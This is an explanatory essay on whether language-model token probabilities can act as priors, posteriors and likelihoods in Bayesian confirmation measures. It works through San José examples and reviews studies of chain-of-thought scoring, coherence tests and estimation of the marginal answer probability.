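# Whether language-model token probabilities can serve as likelihoods in confirmation measures

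## What confirmation measures require, and how they are applied to a model's reasoning

A confirmation measure is a function that uses a few probabilities to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. Philosophers of science developed these measures in the twentieth century, largely to understand how experiments support theories. Researchers who study large language models now compute closely related numbers. Many of these models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they give a final answer. A researcher can compare the probability of that answer when the reasoning is in the model's context with its probability when the model has to answer immediately, and interpret the difference as how much the reasoning supports the answer.

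The comparison is hard to interpret because confirmation theorists usually take probabilities to be a rational agent's degrees of belief in claims. A language model instead assigns probabilities to the pieces of text that could come next.

### From next tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. From a context (the instructions, the question, any reasoning so far) it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a longer string is a product. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, write the probability of an answer A with T tokens, given a question Q and reasoning C, as

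P(A | Q, C) = P(A₁ | Q, C) × P(A₂ | Q, C, A₁) × … × P(A_T | Q, C, A₁, …, A_T₋₁)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Costa Rica, and "San José" is two tokens long. If the model gives "San" a probability of 0.40 and "José" a probability of 0.75 after "San", the answer has a probability of 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Researchers mostly use natural logarithms, measured in nats, because they turn the product into a sum, which here is −0.916 + (−0.288) = −1.204.

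To measure an answer's probability after some reasoning, the researcher has to bring the model to the point of answering. *STEP* (2026), a method for estimating whether a model's answer will be correct, cuts the reasoning short, appends the words "Final Answer:" and takes the next-token distribution. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of a single letter is enough. The answer probability is the probability of the answer string given the question and one particular piece of reasoning. The same procedure with no reasoning in the context gives the direct-answer probability.

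### The measures

In ordinary speech, "the evidence confirms the hypothesis" can mean that the hypothesis is now probable or that it is more probable than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) calls the first sense firmness and the second relevance. In its example, a positive test for a rare disease raises the probability of the disease, but the disease may still be improbable. Comparing an answer's probability with and without reasoning concerns relevance. If the reasoning lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.90, it disconfirms the answer in this sense, even though the answer is still probable.

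Write h for the hypothesis and e for the evidence. The prior P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior P(h | e) its probability afterwards. The likelihood P(e | h) runs in the other direction: it is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. Four measures matter here:

- the difference measure, P(h | e) − P(h)
- the log-ratio measure, ln [P(h | e) / P(h)]
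- the weight of evidence, ln [P(e | h) / P(e | not-h)], the logarithm of the likelihood ratio
- the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, [P(e | h) − P(e | not-h)] / [P(e | h) + P(e | not-h)]

If the probability of "San José" is 0.30 without the reasoning and 0.90 with it, the difference is 0.60 and the log ratio is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The weight of evidence is the log of the likelihood ratio (LR), which can be calculated from the odds, the probability of the answer divided by the probability of everything else. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times LR, so the two answer probabilities are enough to calculate LR without measuring a likelihood. The odds rise from 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 to 0.90/0.10 = 9, a factor of 21, so the weight of evidence is ln 21, or 3.04 nats. The Kemeny–Oppenheim measure rescales LR to the range from −1 to 1. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian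 Measures of Evidential Support*, note that it equals (LR − 1)/(LR + 1), which here is 20/22 = 0.91.

The choice of measure can settle which piece of reasoning comes out as the stronger one, as two further cases show.

| Probability of the answer | Difference | Log ratio | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 21 | 3.04 | 0.91 |
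| 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 to 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 111 | 4.71 | 0.98 |

The log ratio gives the first two rows the same score, although one answer ends up nearly certain and the other still improbable. The weight of evidence ranks the last row highest, because going from a one-in-ten chance of error to one in a thousand takes strong evidence. The difference measure gives that same step a low score. The log ratio also has an upper limit that depends on the starting probability (1.20 nats when starting from 0.30), while the weight of evidence has no upper limit. Such disagreements are common among confirmation measures. Crupi and colleagues give four pairs of evidence and hypothesis that eight measures from the literature rank in eight different orders.

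According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the likelihood-ratio family of measures, which includes the weight of evidence and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, comes from requiring that a piece of evidence have the same force whether or not another, independent piece is already known. The difference family comes from requiring that widening a claim from "h₁" to "h₁ or h₂", where the two are mutually exclusive, add support exactly when the evidence makes h₂ more probable.

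The log ratio has the fewest defenders, partly because of how it treats negations. It seems natural that the reasoning should count against "some other city" exactly as much as it supports "San José". The probability of "some other city" falls from 0.70 to 0.10, which gives a difference of −0.60 and a weight of −3.04, the same figures as above with the sign reversed. But the log ratio is −1.95, when symmetry would require −1.10. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, count this against the measure, though they admit that they have no conclusive argument for the symmetry. Most language-model studies use the log ratio anyway, probably because the software returns log-probabilities.

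### Posterior or likelihood

In machine learning, "likelihood" often means the probability a model gives a string, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use it this way for whole sequences. In confirmation theory, a likelihood is always the likelihood of some hypothesis. Whether the probability a model gives an answer is a likelihood in this sense therefore depends on what one takes the hypothesis to be.

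Most people would describe the answer as the hypothesis and the reasoning as the evidence. The probability of the answer after the reasoning is then the posterior, and its probability when the model answers directly stands in for the prior. The likelihood would be the probability that the model writes this reasoning given that the answer is San José. Models write the reasoning before the answer, so the probabilities usually read from them do not include this likelihood.

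Conversely, a researcher who sees only the final answer might ask what can be inferred from it about the reasoning behind it. The reasoning is then the hypothesis, the answer is the evidence, and the answer probability is a likelihood in the strict sense. Some methods also treat reasoning as what is being supported. In *MITS* (2025), a search method that scores candidate lines of reasoning, the support comes from the question. The score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the reasoning given the question divided by its probability without the question.

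The log ratio cannot tell the two readings apart. Eells and Fitelson prove it in one line from Bayes' theorem:

ln [P(h | e) / P(h)] = ln [P(e | h) / P(e)]

In the example, suppose the model would write this reasoning one time in a thousand. (Real reasoning texts are far less probable than that.) The reasoning triples the probability of the answer, so the answer must triple the probability of the reasoning, from 0.001 to 0.003, and the log ratio is 1.10 in both directions. The difference measure is 0.60 for the reasoning's support of the answer, but 0.002 for the answer's support of the reasoning. The weight of evidence is 3.04 nats in the first direction and only about 1.10 in the second, because many other lines of reasoning would have led to San José.

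Eells and Fitelson regard this symmetry as a defect. In their example, the fact that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but the fact that it is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades. The difference measure is 1/2 in the first case and 1/52 in the second, while the log ratio is the same in both. In a study of language models, a log ratio therefore measures how strongly an answer and a piece of reasoning are associated. Calling it the support that the reasoning gives the answer is an interpretation, since the number would be the same if the support ran the other way.

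### How studies use these quantities

Much work on language models scores reasoning step by step. If P_k is the probability of the answer after k steps, the gain from step k is ln (P_k / P_k₋₁), which is the log-ratio measure with the earlier steps as background. The gains add up to the total. If the probability of "San José" goes from 0.30 to 0.45, stays there for a step and then rises to 0.90, the three gains are 0.41, 0 and 0.69, which sum to 1.10. The last step's share of the total still depends on the measure. It is 63% by log ratio, 75% by difference and 79% by weight of evidence.

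An early example is ReCEval, a method for grading reasoning without a model solution to compare it with. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, built part of it on pointwise V-information, which measures how much easier an input x makes it to predict an output y for models of some family V:

PVI(x → y) = −log g′[∅](y) + log g[x](y)

Here g and g′ are trained models from the family, g with access to x and g′ without. The paper takes x to be a reasoning step and y to be the chain's answer, right or wrong. It gives both models the earlier steps and grades a chain by its worst step. To test the scores, the paper plants errors in chains of deductions and measures the rank correlation between score and error. For irrelevant sentences the correlation was 0.67, against 0.54 for the best competing method. For steps repeated word for word it was 0.66, while one competitor reached 0.83. So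 the quantity does reflect whether a step contributes to the answer, though other tools are better at detecting verbatim repetition.

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, look for the point at which reasoning goes wrong. On their assumptions, once the reasoning requires an operation the model never learned, later steps add no further information about the correct answer, so the average gain in its log-probability drops to zero. They estimate this gain with a separate "supervisor" model, trained to predict the correct answer from the reasoning so far. The supervisor's probabilities reflect how well a model trained for this task can predict the answer from the text, and they may differ from those of the model that wrote it.

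Other studies use probabilities from the same model that wrote the reasoning. *Think or Not?* (2025) measures them over a fixed list of candidate answers after every step, and computes both the fall in overall uncertainty and the change for the correct answer. (The printed formula for the latter has the earlier probability in the numerator, so a helpful step gets a negative score.) On questions that the model went on to answer correctly, it already gave the correct answer a higher probability before any reasoning, so a small gain may mean only that there was little left to gain. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, average the log-probability of the correct answer over its tokens and compare each step with the best value so far, starting from a baseline without reasoning. Most steps added almost nothing, and only 4% showed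 a gain above 0.5. They then used the gains as a training reward. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists information gain, along with tracking the model's confidence in the correct answer during the reasoning, among the methods for judging whether written reasoning is faithful. Faithful reasoning must reflect what actually produced the answer, which is a much stronger requirement than being informative.

The closest match to textbook confirmation theory is a study using biology hypotheses, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Igoe, Grand and colleagues assembled 96,000 hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, and showed models up to 16 related experimental results for each. After every result they recorded the model's probability for the hypothesis and computed the change in log odds. They report this change in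 decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so a factor of 21 is 13.2 decibans. The models stated most of these probabilities in words, so the findings apply to token probabilities only by analogy.

This setting also differs from a chain of thought because Igoe and colleagues supply new observations, while a model that reasons from the question alone observes nothing new. An ideal Bayesian agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so it would gain nothing from working through the steps. The same difficulty arises with Einstein's theory of gravity, which drew support from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. One proposal is that the new evidence was the logical discovery that the theory entailed the anomaly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, modelling uncertainty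 about logical facts with probabilities is not trivial. A rise from 0.30 to 0.90 through reasoning alone makes sense as confirmation only for a reasoner with limited powers. Language models fit that description, but the standard theorems do not automatically apply to such reasoners.

### Four conditions

All the measures assume that their probabilities belong to one coherent distribution. A language model must meet three conditions to satisfy this assumption, and claims about truth require a fourth.

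The rival answers must form a fixed set whose probabilities sum to one. Calculating the weight of evidence requires a probability for "not San José", which can be taken from the model's output only if it is clear which strings count as other answers. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and that without reasoning the model puts 0.09 on A, 0.21 on B and the remaining 0.70 on strings that are not answers, such as "Let me think". With reasoning it puts 0.90 on A and 0.10 on B. Counting only the two options, A rises from 0.30 to 0.90, as in the running example, which gives a log ratio of 1.10 and a weight of evidence of 3.04. On the raw figures, A rises from 0.09 to 0.90, which gives a log ratio of 2.30 and a weight of evidence of 4.51. The raw figures give higher values because they also include the model's increased probability of answering at all.

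The prior and the posterior must come from one probability model. In a single distribution over reasoning and answers, the prior is the average of the posteriors over all the reasoning the model might write, each weighted by the probability of that reasoning. Bayes' theorem depends on this, and so does the step from two answer probabilities to a likelihood ratio. ReCEval takes its two terms from two separately trained models. Even if both terms come from one model, the prior is measured by forcing an immediate answer and the posterior is measured after the reasoning. The probability of a forced immediate answer may not equal the average that the prior should be. If it doesn't, the score mixes the effect of the reasoning with the effect of forcing an immediate answer.

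The probability axioms give logically equivalent statements the same probability, so a confirmation measure cannot distinguish between two ways of putting the same evidence or the same hypothesis. Language models, however, can respond differently to equivalent wordings. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports how much weight models gave to 64 observations presented either as a full record or as a summary, measured as an equivalent number of observations. When three models answered directly, the record counted as 17 to 30 observations and the summary as 16 to 107. After a reasoning step, both counted as 58 to 67. The inconsistency thus appears mainly in direct answers, which is a problem for a confirmation measure that takes its prior from one.

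Calibration, the agreement between probabilities and how often the answers are right, matters only if the score is meant to support a claim about truth. A model can rank answers well without being calibrated. In the biology experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%. Igoe and colleagues also test whether the updates are the right size. A change of 13.2 decibans should correspond to a 21-fold change in the odds that the hypothesis turns out true. They find that models update more than the outcomes justify, and that the order of the evidence matters. If the true change in log odds were half of what a model's update implied, an apparent factor of 21 would really be about 4.6.

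### What a score can be evidence about

How many of these conditions a study must meet depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. A conclusion about the model's output behaviour requires the fewest. Taken literally, the probabilities in the running example mean that if one sampled the final answer many times without adjusting the model's probabilities, San José would come up in about 30 of 100 direct replies and about 90 of 100 replies after this reasoning. The difference measure gives the change in this frequency, which describes the model's behaviour whether or not San José is the capital of Costa Rica. This is enough for some purposes, such as finding steps one could delete without changing the answer.

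A conclusion about the model's degree of belief also requires that the probability behave like a belief. Whatever belief amounts to in a language model, it should not depend on how the question is phrased, and it should respond to evidence in roughly the right proportion. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests the second condition on small inference problems with a known exact solution. Without reasoning, the model Gemma-4-31B-it identified the most probable of four hypotheses but distributed the probability incorrectly among them. With reasoning, it recovered the exact posterior. This result supports using the answer probability after reasoning as a measure of something like belief, at least where the model can do the calculation. It is also evidence against using the direct-answer probability as a prior, since part of the difference between the two probabilities may reflect how badly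 the model calculates when it has to answer immediately.

A high confirmation score does not show that an answer is true. Suppose the answer whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90 is wrong, and the only alternative is the correct one. The probability of the correct answer then falls from 0.70 to 0.10, even though the entropy of the model's answers, a standard measure of uncertainty, drops from 0.61 to 0.33 nats. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a fall in uncertainty does not by itself imply progress toward a valid answer. They also measured how often the two occur together in sixteen open-weight models on four sets of reasoning problems. The link was unreliable in base models, which are trained only to predict text. It generally grew stronger with further training, but could weaken again on problems too hard for the model. A confirmation score can therefore track truth for one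 model on one kind of question but not for another, so a researcher who wants to use it as evidence about the answer first has to test it on questions with known answers.

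## Whether the prior and the posterior come from one probability model

Bayes' theorem requires the prior to be the marginal answer probability, which is the average of the probabilities the model gives the answer after all the reasoning it might write. The direct-answer probability is a popular substitute because it takes only one computation.

### Two candidates for the prior

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, treat reasoning as a hidden variable and write the marginal answer probability as a sum over every text C that the model might produce as its reasoning:

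P(A | Q) = Σ_C P(C | Q) × P(A | Q, C)

They note that this differs from the model's "non-thinking" probability of the same answer. The two differ because the model's context differs. In their set-up, the context for an answer contains the question, the reasoning and a marker that closes the reasoning, whereas a direct prompt leaves the reasoning out or closes it before it has begun. The direct-answer probability is therefore best seen as the answer's probability conditional on empty reasoning. A model that has learned to reason almost never writes empty reasoning, so this term has almost no weight in the sum, and it can be far from the average of the others.

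Suppose a model has two equally likely lines of reasoning for a question, and it gives the answer a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The marginal answer probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The direct-answer probability could also be 0.5, but 0.3 or 0.95 would be just as consistent with these numbers.

For a single prompt, the products of a language model's next-token probabilities define one distribution over texts. The marginal probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the texts that give that answer, so a prior and a posterior computed from this distribution must be consistent with each other. They may be inconsistent if a researcher takes them from two different prompts and treats them as the prior and posterior of one claim.

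### The average posterior equals the prior

If the model samples its reasoning from its own distribution, the average posterior is

Σ_C P(C | Q) × P(A | Q, C) = Σ_C P(A, C | Q) = P(A | Q)

Each product on the left is the probability that the model writes the reasoning C and then the answer A. Adding these up over all C gives the probability of A. So a coherent reasoner may expect to change its mind, but not in any particular direction. If it expected the evidence to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 on average, its probability should already have been 0.7.

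The average score on the difference measure is therefore exactly zero. In the example, one line of reasoning scores +0.4 and the other −0.4.

A prior taken from a direct-answer prompt breaks the rule. Suppose that the direct prompt gives "San José" a probability of 0.30, and that three equally likely pieces of reasoning raise it to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. The marginal probability of the answer, averaged over the reasoning, is then 0.70 rather than 0.30.

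| Probability after reasoning | Difference from direct (0.30) | Difference from marginal (0.70) | Weight of evidence from direct | Weight of evidence from marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.20 | 3.04 | 1.35 |
| 0.70 | +0.40 | 0 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0.85 | −0.85 |

Measured against the direct-answer probability, all three pieces of reasoning seem to support the answer, with an average gain of 0.40. That average depends only on the two baselines, and would be the same if the probability were 0.70 after every piece of reasoning, regardless of its content. The last row is the most misleading, because its reasoning makes the answer less likely than the model's usual reasoning does, yet it receives a positive score.

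The error is constant for a given question and answer. It adds 0.40 to every difference, 0.85 nats to every log ratio and 1.69 nats to every weight of evidence, so it doesn't change the ranking of different pieces of reasoning for the same question. Comparisons between questions are unreliable because the constant varies by question. A question could appear to be the one where reasoning helped most only because the model does badly on it when it has to answer immediately.

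The same problem arises at every step when reasoning is scored step by step. If a researcher cuts the reasoning off after step k and forces an answer, the result is the answer's probability given that the reasoning stops there. The expected-posterior rule instead requires the answer's probability averaged over all the ways the model might have continued. The probability of a forced answer can therefore jump at a step just because the question is easier for the model to answer from that point, even if the step didn't change the likely outcome of the full reasoning.

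### What the rule implies for logarithms

Most studies of language models report log ratios, and these have different averages. Take one fixed answer, for instance the correct one, and average its log ratio over the reasoning that the model writes:

Σ_C P(C | Q) × ln [P(A | Q, C) / P(A | Q)] ≤ ln [Σ_C P(C | Q) × P(A | Q, C) / P(A | Q)] = ln 1 = 0

The inequality holds because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal only if the answer has the same probability after every piece of reasoning. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the log ratios are ln 1.8 = 0.59 and ln 0.2 = −1.61, which average −0.51 nats.

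The result changes if the researcher scores whichever answer the model itself goes on to sample. The average is then

Σ_C P(C | Q) × Σ_A P(A | Q, C) × ln [P(A | Q, C) / P(A | Q)]

This is the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is never negative. In the example, the model samples the favoured answer nine times in ten after either line of reasoning, so the mutual information is 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × (−1.61) = 0.37 nats.

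An average of this kind is positive whenever the answer varies with the reasoning, so a positive value is no sign that the reasoning is good. Suppose a model tossed a coin in its reasoning to choose between two answers and always gave the one it chose. Its average would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the highest possible value for two equally likely answers, but it would be right half the time.

The average weight of evidence can be positive or negative. If two equally likely pieces of reasoning give a fixed answer probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, its marginal probability is 0.80 and the average weight of evidence for it is +1.13 nats. By symmetry, the average for "not this answer" is −1.13 nats.

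These facts help in checking published results. If a study reports that sampled reasoning raises the log-probability of the correct answer on average, then either its baseline is a direct answer rather than the same model's marginal answer probability, or it has selected its reasoning. Selection alone can have a large effect. In the example, suppose the answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is correct, and a researcher keeps only the runs that end with it. Nine in ten of those runs contain the favourable reasoning, so the average log ratio rises from −0.51 to +0.37 nats, although the model performs no better than chance.

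Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the same pair of probabilities in their proof that falling uncertainty does not imply progress toward a valid answer. A model starts with probability 0.5 on the correct answer and 0.5 on a wrong one, then writes one of two tokens with equal probability. One token raises the correct answer's probability to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.1. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, but the expected gain in the correct answer's log probability is ½ ln 0.36, or −0.51 nats.

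The sign is negative even though the probability of the correct answer averages 0.5 both before and after the token, because a fall to 0.1 lowers the logarithm of the probability more than a rise to 0.9 raises it.

The example also bears on the stepwise informativeness assumption, which gives the paper its name. The assumption requires that the log-probability of the correct answer rise on average over the steps that reduce entropy. For a coherent model, the average change over all steps cannot be positive, so the assumption can hold only if some steps do not reduce entropy and the correct answer loses log-probability on average over those steps. A method that measures only the steps where the model becomes more certain misses these losses.

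Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also prove that, if reasoning carries information about the answer that follows it in the training data, a model that fits the data closely enough will have the same dependence. Its reasoning will then carry information about its own answer, but that answer may still be wrong. In their measurements on grade-school mathematics, the base model Gemma-2-2B had a correlation of −0.53 between its uncertainty and the surprisal (the negative log-probability) of the correct answer, so it tended to assign less probability to the correct answer as it grew more certain. The instruction-tuned version had a correlation of +0.52.

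### Tests of coherence with token probabilities

The marginal answer probability satisfies the expected-posterior rule by construction. It is an empirical question whether the probabilities a model gives for different prompts are consistent with a single distribution.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this on base models in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using short first-person texts in ten categories. In the novelists category, a speaker talks about literature and then says "My favourite author is", and the token probabilities of names such as William Shakespeare and Jane Austen give the priors. For the posteriors, the researchers insert a piece of evidence before the name, for example that the speaker prefers reading social observers. For the likelihoods, which studies of a model's own reasoning usually have to do without, they put the name first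 and measure the probability of the evidence.

The paper compares two numbers for each pair of names. The observed update is the change in the pairwise log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. The expected update is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the change Bayes' theorem requires. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two updates. Among the ten models in the paper's table, the coefficient, calculated from 6,460 cases, ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters. It rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91). The observed update had the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

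The updates were too small in every model, which a correlation would not reveal. The slope of observed against expected updates lay between 0.30 and 0.48, whereas Bayes' theorem requires a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 21 multiplies them by about 4.3. Imran and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found smaller slopes where the evidence was less probable. Random error in the measured likelihood ratios would also reduce the slope, so it may account for part of the shortfall.

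The order of statements is a further complication. A perfect predictor of human writing could give "My favourite author is Jane Austen" followed by a remark about social observers a different probability from the same two statements in reverse order, because people prefer one order. The test shows that these models' token probabilities can be treated only roughly as degrees of belief in claims. The test does not cover the model's own reasoning or models with further training.

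Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, keep the text the same and vary only the order of the calculation. They blank out two neighbouring words in a sentence and compute the probability of the original pair in two ways. One calculation fills in the left word first and then the right word given the left one. The other goes from right to left. For a single distribution the results must agree:

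P(left) × P(right | left) = P(right) × P(left | right)

The difference between the logarithms of the two products equals the difference between the log-ratio support that the left word gives the right one and the support that the right word gives the left one. Whenever the two products differ, the log ratio is therefore not symmetric, and the Bayesian identity that would make it symmetric fails.

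The study tested 18 models on Wikipedia text and on about 2,000 news articles published after the models were trained. Seven were masked models, which learn to fill in blanks, and eleven were autoregressive models, which generate text token by token and were instructed to fill in the blanks. A statistical test found a systematic disagreement in all 18 models on Wikipedia and in 16 of 18 on news. Passing the test is weak evidence of consistency, because it detects only errors that tend in one direction, and a model with large errors that cancel out would pass.

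For autoregressive models, the result partly reflects how well the model follows an unusual instruction. Chat versions of Llama 2, for instance, ranked the true words much lower than the other models did. Wagner and colleagues report larger inconsistencies in autoregressive models than in masked ones, but their summary and discussion give conflicting accounts of whether the inconsistency grows with model size. The study shows that two calculations that should give the same joint probability can differ when they require different prompts. It does not show that a model contradicts itself when it reasons and answers in the ordinary way.

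Training can create such differences too. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that a sequence has the same probability whatever token order is used to factor it into conditional probabilities. They then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, in forward order, backward order or a fixed scrambled order. If training had recovered the true distribution, the order would have made no difference. The predictability of texts correlated above 0.99 between forward and backward models, but forward models consistently gave the texts higher probabilities, and the gap widened with model size. Scrambled models did much worse than both. Methods such as RECEVAL take the prior and the posterior from two separately trained models, so some of the difference between the models may come from training, even when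 their data are identical.

### Evidence of different kinds

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, come closer to the usual practice of comparing an answer with and without supporting text. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions (SciQ), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), either alone or with evidence. Confirming evidence was the explanation supplied with the dataset. Conflicting evidence was the same explanation with its sentences replaced by contradictory ones, and irrelevant evidence was the explanation of another question. Coincidental evidence reached the right answer through a guess, a vague memory or, in mathematics, incorrect working. The researchers measured confidence by asking the model to state it, sampling repeated answers and reading token probabilities. The token-probability results follow.

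| Model and dataset | No evidence | Confirming | Coincidental | Irrelevant | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.671 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.834 | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.699 | 0.759 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 0.218 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.172 | 0.738 |
| GPT-4o, science | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.565 | 0.653 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.837 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
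| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.354 | 0.865 | 0.540 | 0.299 | 0.372 |

Confirming evidence raised the probability in all six rows, as it should (p = 0.06, with only six pairs to compare). Coincidental evidence also raised it, in most rows by about as much. Some increase is reasonable because even a guess can carry a little information, but a lucky guess should raise the probability less than a sound explanation does. Only GPT-4o on mathematics clearly distinguished the two. The increases were probably so similar because both kinds of text contain the right answer.

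Irrelevant evidence should leave the probability unchanged, but it lowered the probability in every row, by 0.06 on average (p = 0.01). Comparing a prompt that includes a text with one that doesn't therefore measures more than the effect of the text's content.

Conflicting evidence had no consistent effect on the probability, which fell in three rows and rose in three. In the most striking case, GPT-3.5 on mathematics, it rose from 0.218 to 0.738 while accuracy fell from 9.8% to 2.8%. The probability appears to be the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, so the model had probably adopted the wrong answer that the evidence suggested. If so, the two probabilities are for different hypotheses, and their difference is not a confirmation score for either. A researcher has to fix the answer string before comparing probabilities.

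In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence, for example by attributing a statement to a reputable source or to an anonymous post. Stronger evidence raised the confidence the models stated in words (p = 0.015) and the agreement among sampled answers (p = 0.038), but had no detectable effect on token probabilities (p = 0.76). Findings about one kind of probability therefore do not carry over to another.

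### Stated and judged probabilities

Tests of newer models have relied mainly on the models' written answers. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the sum behind the marginal answer probability in seven frontier models, using probabilities that the models stated as numbers. In each problem, the model has to infer a hidden fact from records, such as whether a news source is careful, based on its past reports. In separate calls, Potash asked for the probability of a claim, the probability of each state of the hidden fact, and the probability of the claim given each state. The conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states, should sum to the probability that the model gave the claim directly.

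GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12 in log odds, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, 0.37, which is about nine points near a probability of one half. Gaps were close to zero on the computer-generated problems that stated every number. On fault-diagnosis problems with only verbal descriptions, six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11, so turning phrases such as "usually" into probabilities was not the main difficulty. The gaps were much larger on verbally described problems whose claim combined several linked sub-claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. Asking some questions in three wordings let Potash separate unstable answers from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap of 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero when the wording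 changed, while a substantial part of Gemini's remained.

So the best current models can be nearly coherent when they reason and then state a probability. This doesn't transfer to token probabilities after a forced answer. The hidden variable was also a fact about the world, whereas the marginal answer probability averages over the model's own reasoning. Where the two routes disagreed strongly, the weighted sum was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but it had the larger average error for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro. This matters for the choice of prior, because averaging over cases makes probabilities consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

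The expected-posterior rule itself is the subject of a study by He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. (A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value equals its present value.) They had six models reason about forecasting questions, debates over values and decisions on academic papers. Because they distrust both token probabilities and stated confidence as measures of belief, they had another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line:

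change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a coherent reasoner because the prior belief should not predict the direction of the change. It was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with chain-of-thought reasoning, so models tended to move further toward the side they already favoured. The average slope was 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for debates over values. With a slope of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.3. Set-ups with larger slopes also made less accurate predictions on forecasting questions.

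Random error in the ratings is unlikely to explain this, because overestimating the prior belief makes the subsequent change look smaller, which pushes the slope below zero. A shared bias in the judge's ratings is harder to exclude, although two human raters agreed fairly well with the judge (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72). But the score would not detect the fault in the San José example. If forcing a direct answer lowered every prior by 0.40, the intercept β₀ would absorb the whole shift and the slope would stay at zero. A researcher also has to check the average change to detect such a shift.

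### Estimating the marginal answer probability

The remedy is to replace the direct-answer probability with an estimate of the average. The researcher samples N pieces of reasoning from the model, reads the probability of the chosen answer after each, and takes the mean. The samples must come from the same prompt and sampling settings as the reasoning under study, since these help define the distribution. They should also exclude the reasoning being scored, because including it as one of 16 samples, for example, would shrink the difference between its probability and the mean by one sixteenth.

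The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the answer probabilities divided by √N, where N is the number of samples. If the answer probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with equal frequency, their standard deviation is 0.4. Sixteen samples then give a standard error of 0.10, which corresponds to an error of about 0.4 nats in the weight of evidence when the estimate is near one half. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 400 samples.

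One can also let the model answer each time and count how often the chosen answer appears. For a single answer string, this is less precise (0.125 instead of 0.10 with 16 samples) because sampling the final answer adds randomness. Counting can be more precise when an answer has many acceptable wordings. Zhou and colleagues compare counting correct answers with a method that picks one correct wording at random, reads its probability and multiplies it by the number of wordings. With ten wordings and a total probability of 0.6, the worst-case variance is 0.24 for counting and 3.24 for the random-wording method.

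The logarithm of an estimated average is too low on average, which biases the log ratio upward. With 16 samples in the example, the bias is only about 0.02 nats, but it becomes serious for answers that depend on rare reasoning. If one piece of reasoning in a hundred leads to an answer and the rest give it practically no probability, 16 samples will miss that reasoning 85% of the time, and the estimated prior will be close to zero.

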